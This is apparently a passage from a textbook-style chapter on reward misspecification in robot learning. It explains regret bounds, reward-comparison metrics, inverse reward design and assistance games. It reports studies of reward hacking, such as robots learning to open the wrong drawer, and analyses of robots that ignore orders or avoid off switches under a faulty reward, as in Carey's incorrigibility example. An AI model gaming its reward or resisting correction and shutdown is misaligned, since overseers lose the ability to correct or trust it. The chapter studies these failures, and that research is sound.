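If the learned reward is nearly right everywhere, policy regret can't be large. Suppose the learned reward $\hat R$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward $R$ for every transition. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under $R$ and $\hat\pi$ the best policy under $\hat R$. A policy's true return is the sum of its rewards under $R$, and its learned return is the sum under $\hat R$.

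1. For any one policy, the two rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on the first step, $\gamma\varepsilon$ on the second, $\gamma^2\varepsilon$ on the third and so on. Its true and learned returns therefore differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.
2. So the learned return of $\pi^*$ is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ below its true return.
3. The learned return of $\hat\pi$ is at least as high as that of $\pi^*$, because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under $\hat R$.
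4. The true return of $\hat\pi$ is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ below its learned return.

Adding the two gaps gives

$$\text{policy regret} \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 and $\gamma$ = 0.9, the robot loses at most 2 points. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, it loses at most 20, because when a small mistake is repeated at every step, the later ones are discounted much less.

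A robot can lose the full amount. Suppose it must choose one of two jobs and repeat it forever. One job is worth 0.2 points per step and the other is worth nothing, but the learned reward is 0.1 too low for the useful job and 0.1 too high for the useless one. Both jobs then have a learned reward of 0.1, so the robot may pick the useless one. If it does, it loses 0.2 points per step, or a discounted total of 2 points at $\gamma$ = 0.9.

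For other rewards, the limit is far above the actual regret. In the shelf example, the shaped reward differed from the original by up to 10 points per move, which gives a limit of 200. The regret was zero because shaping doesn't change how a reward ranks policies.

### Why a small average error isn't enough

To use this limit, an engineer would have to know the largest error anywhere, and nobody can check every situation a robot might reach. An engineer can measure the average error on recorded data. Suppose the learned reward is exactly right in 999 recorded situations out of 1,000, and in the remaining one it gives 10 points for something worthless. The average error is 0.01. Using 0.01 as $\varepsilon$ would suggest a regret of at most 0.2 at $\gamma$ = 0.9. But if the robot can bring about the faulty situation at every step, it will. If useful work was worth 1 point per step, the robot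 loses a discounted total of 10 points, fifty times the limit of 0.2.

Optimisation changes which situations occur, so an error that was rare in the data becomes common if it attracts the policy. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) therefore averages the error over the states and actions that the trained policy visits. This would expose the faulty situation, but it can miss errors that make an option look worse than it is. If a robot scores the long route at −8 instead of −6, and the short route correctly at −7, it takes the short route. The average error is then zero, because the robot never takes the long route, but it gets one point less than it could have.

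Reward hacking means raising the training reward while failing to do what the person wanted. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a narrower, testable definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. It requires the learned and true rewards to be positively correlated over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Hacking occurs if training on the learned reward produces a policy that gets a lower true reward than the reference policy. The correlation places no constraint on situations the reference policy never reaches, so, as Liu and colleagues show, the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad without contradicting the data. Tien and colleagues' feeding robot reached such a situation when it moved the spoon behind the person's head.

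The failure may not show at the start of training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of language models and related models, notes that high scores correlate with real quality early on, but that the model later produces unfamiliar outputs, whose scores depend mostly on superficial features.

### Stronger learners

If a policy has to find a situation where the reward is wrong before it can exploit the error, a more capable learner should do more damage with the same reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this with nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulations: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid.

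In one traffic simulation, a learned policy controlled a car joining a motorway. The true objective included short average journey times, but the training reward used average speed instead. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, but larger networks learned to stop on the slip road. The cars already on the motorway outnumbered those joining it, so average speed rose even though the stopped car made no progress.

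The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of these it fell suddenly, when the network passed a certain size and the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. An engineer who extrapolated from smaller networks would have had no warning. Most of the flawed rewards were strongly correlated with the true ones. Pan and colleagues also found that giving the traffic policy finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward but left the training reward about the same.

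But four of the flawed rewards did not cause this harm. In one Riverraid case, the training reward favored surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, so their game scores rose too. The effect of a flawed reward therefore depends on what the policy can do to raise it.

### Training with a penalty for change

One common precaution is to penalise the robot for moving away from its initial policy $\pi_0$, for example one that it learned by imitating people. The robot then maximises

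$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $r$ is the score of a whole attempt, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy can shift probability freely between attempts, the best one is

$$\pi_\alpha(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\alpha}}{Z}$$

for each possible attempt $\tau$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for $r$ and substitute it into the objective, which becomes $\alpha\log Z - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\alpha)$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi_\alpha$. In other words, training multiplies the probability of each attempt by $e^{r/\alpha}$ and then rescales. This is the Boltzmann-rational formula again, except that it starts from the initial policy and not from equal odds.

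Here is an example with invented scores. A robot succeeds in 17% of its attempts, does the right thing to the wrong object in 14%, and fails in some other way in 69%. The reward model gives these outcomes 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. With $\alpha$ = 0.5:

| Outcome | Before | Score | Multiplier | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.8 | $e^{1.6}$ = 4.95 | 0.842 | 35% |
| Wrong object | 14% | 0.7 | $e^{1.4}$ = 4.06 | 0.568 | 23% |
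| Other failure | 69% | 0.2 | $e^{0.4}$ = 1.49 | 1.029 | 42% |

Success has the highest score, as it should, and its share doubles. But the share of wrong-object failures also grows by two thirds, because they score far above the attempts they replace. When the penalty is strong, an outcome's share grows exactly when its score is above the initial policy's average score, which here is 0.37.

In this example, weakening the penalty first increases wrong-object failures, then reduces them. They reach 29% at $\alpha$ = 0.2 and fall below their original 14% only when $\alpha$ drops to about 0.06. This later decrease depends on success having the highest score. If the scores of 0.8 and 0.7 were swapped, then at $\alpha$ = 0.05 the robot would act on the wrong object in 86% of attempts and succeed in 14%, less often than before training.

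### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, found this pattern in robots trained on Robometer, the network that predicts progress and success from video. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. If the arm failed at its task but pulled the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further, they counted the attempt as a wrong-object failure.

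The initial policy was a diffusion policy trained on demonstrations. This kind of network produces each short burst of movement by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. Luo and colleagues then adjusted the policy with reinforcement learning over 40 rounds of 126 attempts. After each attempt, Robometer estimated the probability of success from eight frames and the instruction, and this estimate was the reward. For comparison, they trained other copies on the simulator's completion signal, which measures how far the middle drawer opened.

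They tested every policy from the same 512 starting conditions. The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of them and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table gives the average changes in percentage points.

| Training reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward, larger version | +5.9 | +11.6 |
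| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both figures rose in all five runs with Robometer. With the completion signal, the change in wrong-object failures was too small to distinguish from zero. Since the task, starting policy and training method were the same, the difference must come from the reward. Three more runs with each of these two rewards gave similar results.

Robometer's published recipe adds a reward for progress at each step and ends the attempt once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, that threshold would have accepted 73% of the successes and 89% of the wrong-object failures.

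Success rose by 10.0 points over all eight runs with Robometer, but even this gain is less impressive because in about half of the additional successes the arm also pulled out the upper drawer. With the completion signal, it did so in about a quarter of the additional successes.

Whether the owner is better off depends on how much they mind the wrong drawer opening. In the five runs behind the table, success rose by 10.2 percentage points, while the share of all attempts, successful or not, in which the arm pulled out the upper drawer rose by 15.7. If a success counts as 1 and an ordinary failure as 0, training on Robometer made things worse for any owner who would deduct more than about 0.65 each time the wrong drawer opens. An owner who counts only successes would see an improvement, and under the definition Liu and colleagues use, no reward hacking took place.

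Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a physical Franka Research 3 arm in front of a matching cabinet. They tested the initial policy, three policies trained on Robometer and three trained on the completion signal, with no further training on the robot. They ran 120 trials for each of these three groups, in mixed order. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the Robometer policies in 24.2% and the completion policies in 10.0%. The Robometer rate was 14.2 percentage points higher than the completion rate (95% interval about 4 to 25). Each Robometer policy made this mistake in 9 to 11 of its 40 trials, and each completion policy in 3 to 5. Success rose from 10.8% with the initial policy to 17.5% with the Robometer policies and 20.0% with the completion policies, but the rise with Robometer could be due to chance.

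### Why the usual checks passed

An engineer would normally check that the reward model separates successes from failures and that the success rate rises during training. Robometer passed both checks. Its AUROC on the initial policy's attempts was 0.850, meaning a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time.

That figure is an average over two very different comparisons. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer and 352 didn't. Against the wrong-drawer failures Robometer's AUROC was 0.539, hardly better than a coin toss, and against the others it was 0.914:

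$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 = 0.850$$

Even a model that scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success would get 0.76 by this formula. That was the error that mattered for training, but wrong-drawer failures made up too little of the test for it to affect the result much.

To find out what Robometer had missed, Luo and colleagues rescored stored videos with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, all the scores dropped almost to zero, so Robometer was using the instruction. But when the instruction named the upper drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher, averaging 0.75 against 0.60. Robometer recognised the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction meant. RoboReward made the same mistake.

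Robometer rarely gave high scores to failures of this kind on Liang and colleagues' benchmark of 52 tasks, but in the drawer scene a wrong-drawer failure scored higher than a randomly chosen success about 46% of the time. Good results across many tasks therefore don't show that a reward model can tell apart the objects in a given scene.

### Predicting the failure before training

An engineer can apply the reweighting formula before training because it requires only the initial policy's attempts and their scores. In the drawer task, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts together. Because wrong-object failures scored well above the overall average, they should become more common with training.

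The formula also gives a rough estimate of how large the changes will be. Luo and colleagues reweighted the initial attempts until the average score had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2, compared with 10.0 and 10.2 in the eight real runs. The method is approximate because training can create behaviour that the initial policy never showed, and because their main training procedure limits the size of each update but does not explicitly penalise total distance from the initial policy. For one of the other rewards, the formula predicted a 28-point gain in success, but the real gain was 15.5.

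The researchers worked out this explanation after seeing the drawer results with Robometer, so a second task was a better test of it. A simulated arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position and ignored its colour, so training would mainly shift the arm's preference between the two positions, and stacks with the decoy would compete with stacks with the target. Robometer tended to score a stack higher when the cube came from the second position, whether it was the target or the decoy.

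Luo and colleagues made a prediction for each of three arrangements before training:

- With the target in the first position and an almost identical red decoy in the second, stacks with the decoy averaged 0.67 and stacks with the target 0.55. They predicted more wrong stacks, and training raised these from 20% to 69% of attempts. Training on the true outcome removed them.
- With the same two cubes swapped, the preferred position held the target. They predicted no increase, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero.
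- With the target back in the first position, they alternated the red decoy with a blue one, which Robometer could recognise more easily. Since the policy made one choice of position for both decoys, the preference for the target with the blue decoy should outweigh the other. Wrong stacks again fell from 18% to zero.

Swapping two cubes reversed the result, which is good evidence for the explanation. The reversal also shows that the engineer has to know which attempts compete. In the swapped arrangement, wrong stacks scored 0.52 and the average for all attempts was 0.34, so an engineer using the rule from the drawer task would have predicted growth that didn't occur.

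Across nine studies on the two tasks, the right version of the rule predicted correctly every time, and seven of the predictions came before training. Each check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. But somebody must sort those attempts by outcome, and the check can reveal the wrong drawer as a separate kind of failure only if that person thinks of it beforehand.

In a more restricted experiment, the robot could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences for its diffusion policy. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 29 settings, so a flawed reward model doesn't always produce this effect. Some runs reached the extreme case from the invented example, in which the wrong object gets the highest scores. In one of these runs, successes on the drawer task fell from 12 of 64 attempts to 4, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54.

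### Removing the credit for the wrong object

A stronger penalty for moving away from the initial policy wouldn't have solved the problem, because it would have reduced successes along with wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues tracked policies as they moved away from a second initial policy, and both outcomes increased at every stage.

Their repair takes away the score that an attempt earns by moving something the instruction doesn't name. After each simulated attempt:

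1. The program restores the simulator's state for each of the eight frames.
2. It puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, and leaves the robot and the named objects as they are.
3. It renders the frames again and gives them to the same Robometer model with the same instruction.

If the arm opened the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer in its original position and the middle one still shut. The average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the average for all attempts, so the rule predicted that these failures would not increase. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, almost the same as with the completion signal. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had done the most harm, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, policies trained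 this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded about as often as the Robometer policies.

Two controls show that the repair depends on moving objects back. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back didn't help. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm, made the robot worse. The initial policy had nudged another drawer in nearly all of its successes, so the rule withheld reward from those too, and successes fell from 88 in 512 attempts to 25.

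The repair needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator that can move objects back. The repair could also hide other damage. If an arm knocked the laptop off the table while delivering a cup, the new frames would show the laptop in its old place, and the robot would lose no reward for the accident. Luo and colleagues didn't include such accidents in their tasks. They suggest that developers should also train reward models on videos in which a robot does the right thing to the wrong object.

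### Comparing rewards directly

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that training a policy and watching it, though a natural way to judge a reward, can mislead. A good reward looks bad if the reinforcement learning fails, and a bad one looks good if its mistakes don't matter in the test. For example, the cup robot inferred the wrong reward, with $w$ = 30, but still took the right route until somebody cluttered the table.

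Their alternative, EPIC, compares two reward functions without training anything. It first removes the effect of shaping by replacing each reward with

$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are a random state, action and next state. If shaping makes it more rewarding to enter $s'$, it makes it less rewarding to leave $s'$ by a matching amount, and the two changes cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, and the distance is

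$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

This is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Gleave and colleagues report that low distances predicted successful training in their experiments, and they prove that

$$\text{policy regret} \le \frac{16K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

where $\|R\|_2$ measures the overall size of the true reward. $K$ is a number large enough that neither reward's best policy, at any step, makes a transition more than $K$ times as likely as it is in the chosen collection. The guarantee covers new environments too, as long as the collection includes what happens there.

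The guarantee is loose in practice. With ten states, two actions and every transition equally likely in the collection, $K$ can be as high as 200. At $\gamma$ = 0.9, even a distance of 0.01 then guarantees only that the regret is at most 320 times the size of the reward. Receiving a reward of that size at every step would give a total of only 10 times its size.

A learned reward can therefore have a low EPIC distance from the true reward and still lead to very bad behavior. Suppose there are 50 states and 4 actions, which give 10,000 possible transitions, and that half the transitions are worth 1 point and half are worth 0. The learned reward is correct except on one transition, in which the robot stays where it is. That transition is worth 0, but the learned reward gives it 2. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is only about 0.02, but a robot that follows the learned reward and can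 reach that state will stay there forever, earning nothing under the true reward.

EPIC has a different problem when it compares learned reward networks. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that, to remove shaping, EPIC needs rewards for transitions outside the training data, where a network's values are inaccurate and can distort the comparison.

A high distance doesn't prove that a robot will behave badly either. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an environment that moves to a random state whatever the robot does. No policy is better than any other there, so regret is zero under every reward. They conclude that no distance can guarantee a minimum regret in every environment. STARC, the distance that Skalse and Abate used to study errors in the human model, does give such a guarantee because it takes the environment's dynamics into account. *STARC*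 (2023) proves that this distance bounds the worst-case regret from below as well as from above, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for two rewards to rank policies similarly. The paper calls its definition of regret fairly strong, and a weaker one might accept more rewards.

### Measures used with people and robots

Researchers who study how robots learn from people mostly use simpler measures. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) reviewed these measures in *Do we use the Right Measure?* and found two main kinds. Parameter-based measures compare the learned reward weights with the true ones. One example is alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors, which is 1 when one vector is a positive multiple of the other. Reward-based measures evaluate how much true reward the robot gets when it plans with the learned weights.

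Wilde and Alonso-Mora show how both can fail with a small vehicle that trades off the length of its path against the jerkiness of the ride. The user gives each feature a weight of 0.5. One estimate is 0.4 for length and 0.6 for jerkiness, and the other is 0.6 for length and 0.4 for jerkiness. Each estimate has an alignment of 0.98 with the user's weights.

| Weights used (length, jerk) | True reward, first destination | True reward, second destination |
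|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 (the user's) | −5.84 | −3.39 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | −5.92 | −3.56 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | −6.36 | −3.39 |

The two estimates have the same alignment, though one leads to over six times the cost of the other on the way to the first destination. A reward-based measure gives them different scores, but an engineer who tested only that destination would choose the estimate that does worse at the second. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large even when alignment is arbitrarily close to 1, and that near-perfect performance in one task guarantees nothing about performance in another.

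They then checked how common such failures are in three tasks: steering a vehicle near people, driving beside another car and serving drinks with a robot arm. The average correlation between alignment and true reward was only 0.41–0.45. The correlation between rewards in two versions of the same task was 0.44 for steering near people and 0.48 for driving beside another car, but 0.80 for serving drinks. These figures may not describe real learning algorithms well, because the "estimates" were weights drawn at random. The relationship might be weaker or stronger for an algorithm whose estimates are already close to the truth.

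Both kinds of measure also require the true weights, which researchers know only when they simulate the person. With real people, researchers can test whether the learned reward predicts new answers, but the result depends on which questions they ask. Tien and colleagues' networks predicted over 92% of comparisons correctly, but some of the robots trained on them almost never succeeded. Wilde and Alonso-Mora recommend testing a learned reward on several tasks, and suggest searching for tasks on which it does badly, since a random selection may miss them.

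## Acting on a reward the robot is unsure of

A robot with a single reward function maximises it everywhere, including in situations where nobody has checked it. A robot can instead take account of a range of possible reward functions when it acts. It might avoid actions that would be very bad under any of them, or let a person decide.

### A written reward as evidence

Suppose an engineer gives the cup robot the reward −(seconds taken) and tests it only on tables with no laptop. The robot behaves well, and is then used on a table with a laptop. Taken literally, its reward implies $w$ = 0. But $w$ = 3 or $w$ = 30 would have produced the same behaviour in every test, so the tests give no evidence that the owner doesn't mind.

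Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm. They treat the reward that the designer wrote, with weights $\tilde\theta$, as a noisy choice made with the training environment in mind. The better the resulting behaviour would be there under the true weights $\theta$, the likelier the designer was to write $\tilde\theta$. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of each candidate for the true reward:

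$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\,\theta\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(\theta)}\,P(\theta)$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ lists the average feature totals of a robot that follows $\tilde\theta$ in the training environment, so $\theta\cdot\tilde\phi$ is the true return of that behaviour. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how good the robot assumes the designer is at writing rewards, and $Z(\theta)$ sums the same exponential over every reward the designer might have written. If the training tables have no laptop, the robot never passes over one, whatever reward the designer writes. The laptop weight therefore drops out, and the robot stays as unsure about it as before.

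Computing $Z$ exactly would mean solving the task once for every reward the designer could have written. One of two shortcuts is to work out how a robot would behave in training under the written reward, treat this behaviour as if a person had demonstrated it $\beta$ times, and run maximum-entropy IRL on the result.

### Avoiding lava that nobody mentioned

The experiments took place in Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, which the written reward didn't penalise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often the robot's path crossed lava in four versions of the task:

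- The robot could recognise lava, but no training map had tested the reward's weight on it.
- The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, lava looked like grass to one and like the target to the other.
- The robot had no lava detector, only 50 noisy measurements per square. The designer's reward came from a linear fit to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target.
- A classifier that knew only those three terrains labelled each square first, and the reward depended on the label.

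A robot that combined the inference with cautious planning entered lava much less often than one that took the written reward literally. This worked even without a lava detector, because rewards that happened to penalise lava's unusual measurements fitted the training behaviour as well as the written one. The version with the classifier was much harder for every method, because once the classifier has labelled a lava square "target", little is left to show that the square is unfamiliar.

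The researchers in this study picked the rewards at random or set the numbers themselves, so the study doesn't test whether real designers make the kind of mistakes the formula assumes. The robot also needs to know which rewards the designer was choosing among, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes explicit.

### The worst plausible reward and the average one

A robot that maximises expected reward and can't learn any more about the reward optimises the average of the possible rewards, weighted by their probability, as in Ramachandran and Amir's result. So knowing the range of possible rewards doesn't by itself make a robot cautious.

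Suppose the robot gives $w$ = 1 a probability of 90% and $w$ = 9 a probability of 10%.

| Route | If $w$ = 1 | If $w$ = 9 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, over the laptop | −5 | −13 | −5.8 | −13 |
| Long | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

The robot takes the short route if it plans for the average reward and the long route if it plans for the worst one. The long route earns 1 point less than the short route nine times in ten and 7 points more the tenth time, so the robot gives up 0.2 points on average to protect against the bad case.

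The worst case depends on where the reward's zero is, which is usually arbitrary. Suppose the engineer awards $w$ points for avoiding the laptop instead of deducting them for crossing it. This adds $w$ to both routes, so the owner's preferences are unchanged for any given $w$. But the short route is now worth −4 for certain and the long route −5 at worst, so the cautious robot carries the cup over the laptop.

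To avoid this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared each path with a reference. They tried the starting state, the average behaviour in training and the other available paths as references. The average behaviour in training worked best, probably because the test maps still allowed similar paths. The researchers expect the best reference to depend on the situation.

The robot can look for the worst candidate reward once per path or once per step. Say that one candidate deducts 5 points for crossing the laptop and another deducts 5 for crossing a pile of letters. A 4 s path over both scores −9 under either candidate, but −14 if the robot applies the worst candidate at each step. Choosing the worst candidate at each step was much more reliable in Lavaland, because the robot had only a sample of possible rewards, and the sample was more likely to contain one bad reward for each terrain than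 a single reward that was bad for all of them.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes a related approach that favours actions whose reward varies little across the candidate reward functions. Either kind of caution also makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold, and suggest that it use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

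### Assistance games

A robot that can still learn has better options than caution. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduced assistance games, in which the robot and the person share a reward. The robot's objective never changes, but the person's actions affect its estimate of how to achieve that objective. For example, if the robot learns that its owner likes coffee, it should bring the owner coffee without coming to like coffee itself.

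When a person and a robot share a reward, the person has a reason to teach the robot. In the paper's example, the person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1-\theta$. If $\theta$ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1. Someone working alone would make two staples, and a robot that expects this would then make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, they lose 0.02 but lead the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50.

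The demonstration that performs a task best may not be the one that teaches a robot most about the reward. In a navigation simulation with 500 random rewards, robots did significantly better when the demonstrator chose paths to be informative, for example by visiting two good areas instead of going straight to the best one. The demonstrators were simulated and had an accurate model of how the robot would learn.

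### Why a robot might leave its off switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses the simplest assistance game that includes a power switch. A robot has a plan worth $U$ to a person, compared with 0 for being off. The person knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

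1. Going ahead is worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$ on average, and switching off is worth 0.
2. A rational person allows the plan if $U$ is positive and stops it if $U$ is negative. Waiting is therefore worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$.
3. Since $\max(U,0)$ is never less than $U$ and never less than 0, waiting is at least as good as either alternative.
4. If the robot considers both a good plan and a bad one possible, waiting is strictly better.

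Suppose the plan has a 70% chance of being worth 2 and a 30% chance of being worth −3. Going ahead is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 on average. If the robot waits, the person vetoes the plan when it is bad, making it worth 0 instead of −3. Waiting is therefore worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 on average, 0.9 more than going ahead.

The gain gets smaller if the person makes mistakes. For a Boltzmann-rational person, who allows the plan with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta U})$, the same plan gives:

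| $\beta$ | Good plan allowed | Bad plan stopped | Value of waiting | Gain over going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100% | 100% | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 88% | 95% | 1.19 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 82% | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | −0.25 |

At $\beta$ = 0 the robot does better by going ahead without permission. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the general trade-off for a robot whose belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

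$$\text{gain} = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{correction})$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows a plan worth $U$, and $\pi'$ is its slope. A correction is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss corrections would cause if they happened at random, as power failures do. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decision follows the plan's value.

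A robot that is certain of $U$ has $\sigma^2 = 0$, so it gains nothing by waiting and loses something whenever the person might err. Sometimes the robot is right not to wait, as in the researchers' example of a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

An engineer can't make the robot as unsure as possible, because it then can't tell which plan to propose. In the researchers' simulations, adding uncertainty beyond what the evidence justified made the robot less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. In the game, the person is the robot's only source of information. If there were another, the robot might have a reason to disable its switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

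### When the range leaves out the truth

The off-switch argument assumes that the robot's probabilities are right. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when they are wrong. In its model, a person orders an action at each step, and the robot infers a reward from the orders and takes the action that this reward favours.

A robot with the right model scores higher if it disobeys mistaken orders. The owner with $w$ = 3 and $\beta$ = 1 orders the short route by mistake 27% of the time. A robot that has learned $w$ takes the long route anyway and averages 0.27 points more per trip than one that always obeys.

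If the robot's features no longer include the laptop and it can consider only rewards that penalize time, none of those rewards makes the long route best, so no order can get the robot to take it. The robot takes the short route every morning, scoring −7, while simply obeying orders would have averaged −6.27. It may be unsure how much the owner dislikes delay, but that uncertainty doesn't help, because every value it considers leads to the same wrong route.

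Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features. Robots that lacked some of the relevant features disobeyed more than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to at first but still learned to do as well as possible. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few when in doubt.

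As with the cup, a wrong $\beta$ did no harm when it only rescaled the whole estimate. But it could mislead a robot that combined the orders with a prior, because $\beta$ doesn't rescale the prior.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a starker example. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows which. One time in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot scores the risky action at 2 or 54 instead. A robot with this error is still unsure which number applies, but both are above 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person orders.

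The error and the bad outcome coincide in 5% of cases, which lowers the average score by 2.5 points per game. No other outcome is worth more than 2 points, so the person expects to lose however they give orders. Adding an off switch that the robot may ignore changes nothing, because ignoring it also scores higher under the faulty reward. The off-switch theorem still holds, but it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct, which is not the case here.

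### Detecting the error, or overriding it

Milli and colleagues propose that a robot test its model before relying on it. The robot first obeys a fixed number of orders. For each one, it finds the reward that best fits that order alone, then checks whether that reward would lead it to do what the person ordered. With a good model, it almost always should. If the check fails too often, the robot obeys from then on. This test has the same purpose as estimating misfit from a push, but uses orders.

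The cup robot without a laptop feature would fail the test on every order to take the long route, so it would stay obedient. In simulation, a robot that used its first ten orders for the test did better than one that skipped the test when features were missing, and just as well when no features were missing.

Carey replies that the test detects only errors that cause bad predictions. Suppose the robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always carries out the bad one. The person always orders the good action and the robot always predicts "that action", so it passes the test with perfect accuracy but keeps doing the wrong thing. A richer set of possible rewards wouldn't fix this. Carey also doubts that a robot could ever be uncertain about everything that matters, because reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable.

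He compares this with a hard-coded switch, which shuts the robot down regardless of its reward. In a version of his game with such a switch, the person can order the safe action and then shut down any robot that disobeys. This strategy earns 1 point from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

The weakness is that a faulty robot may avoid situations in which the switch works. Carey considers two remedies:

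- A large reward for shutting down makes the robot stop resisting, but it then shuts down even when nothing is wrong.
- The robot could receive, on shutdown, whatever it would have expected to earn by continuing. It then accepts the switch if avoiding it costs anything at all. But if it can gain even slightly by avoiding the switch, perhaps by using its parts for something else, it will.

Carey leaves the problem unsolved. He recommends aiming for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the robot has a small incentive to keep. He thinks this is feasible within assistance games.

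### Planning against every correlated reward

A more recent method replaces the model of the person with an assumption about the reward's overall quality. Liu and colleagues assume that the learned reward has correlation $r$ with the true reward over the situations a reference policy visits. They then look for the policy with the best worst-case performance across all rewards with that correlation.

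First they rescale the learned reward to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Call the result $\hat R$. Any true reward on the same scale must equal $r\hat R$ plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a part that is uncorrelated with $\hat R$. The worst such part penalises the policy for whatever it does more often than the reference policy, except where $\hat R$ accounts for the change. Its effect gives the quantity to maximise:

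$$r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat R] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat R]^2}$$

The divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from those of the reference policy.

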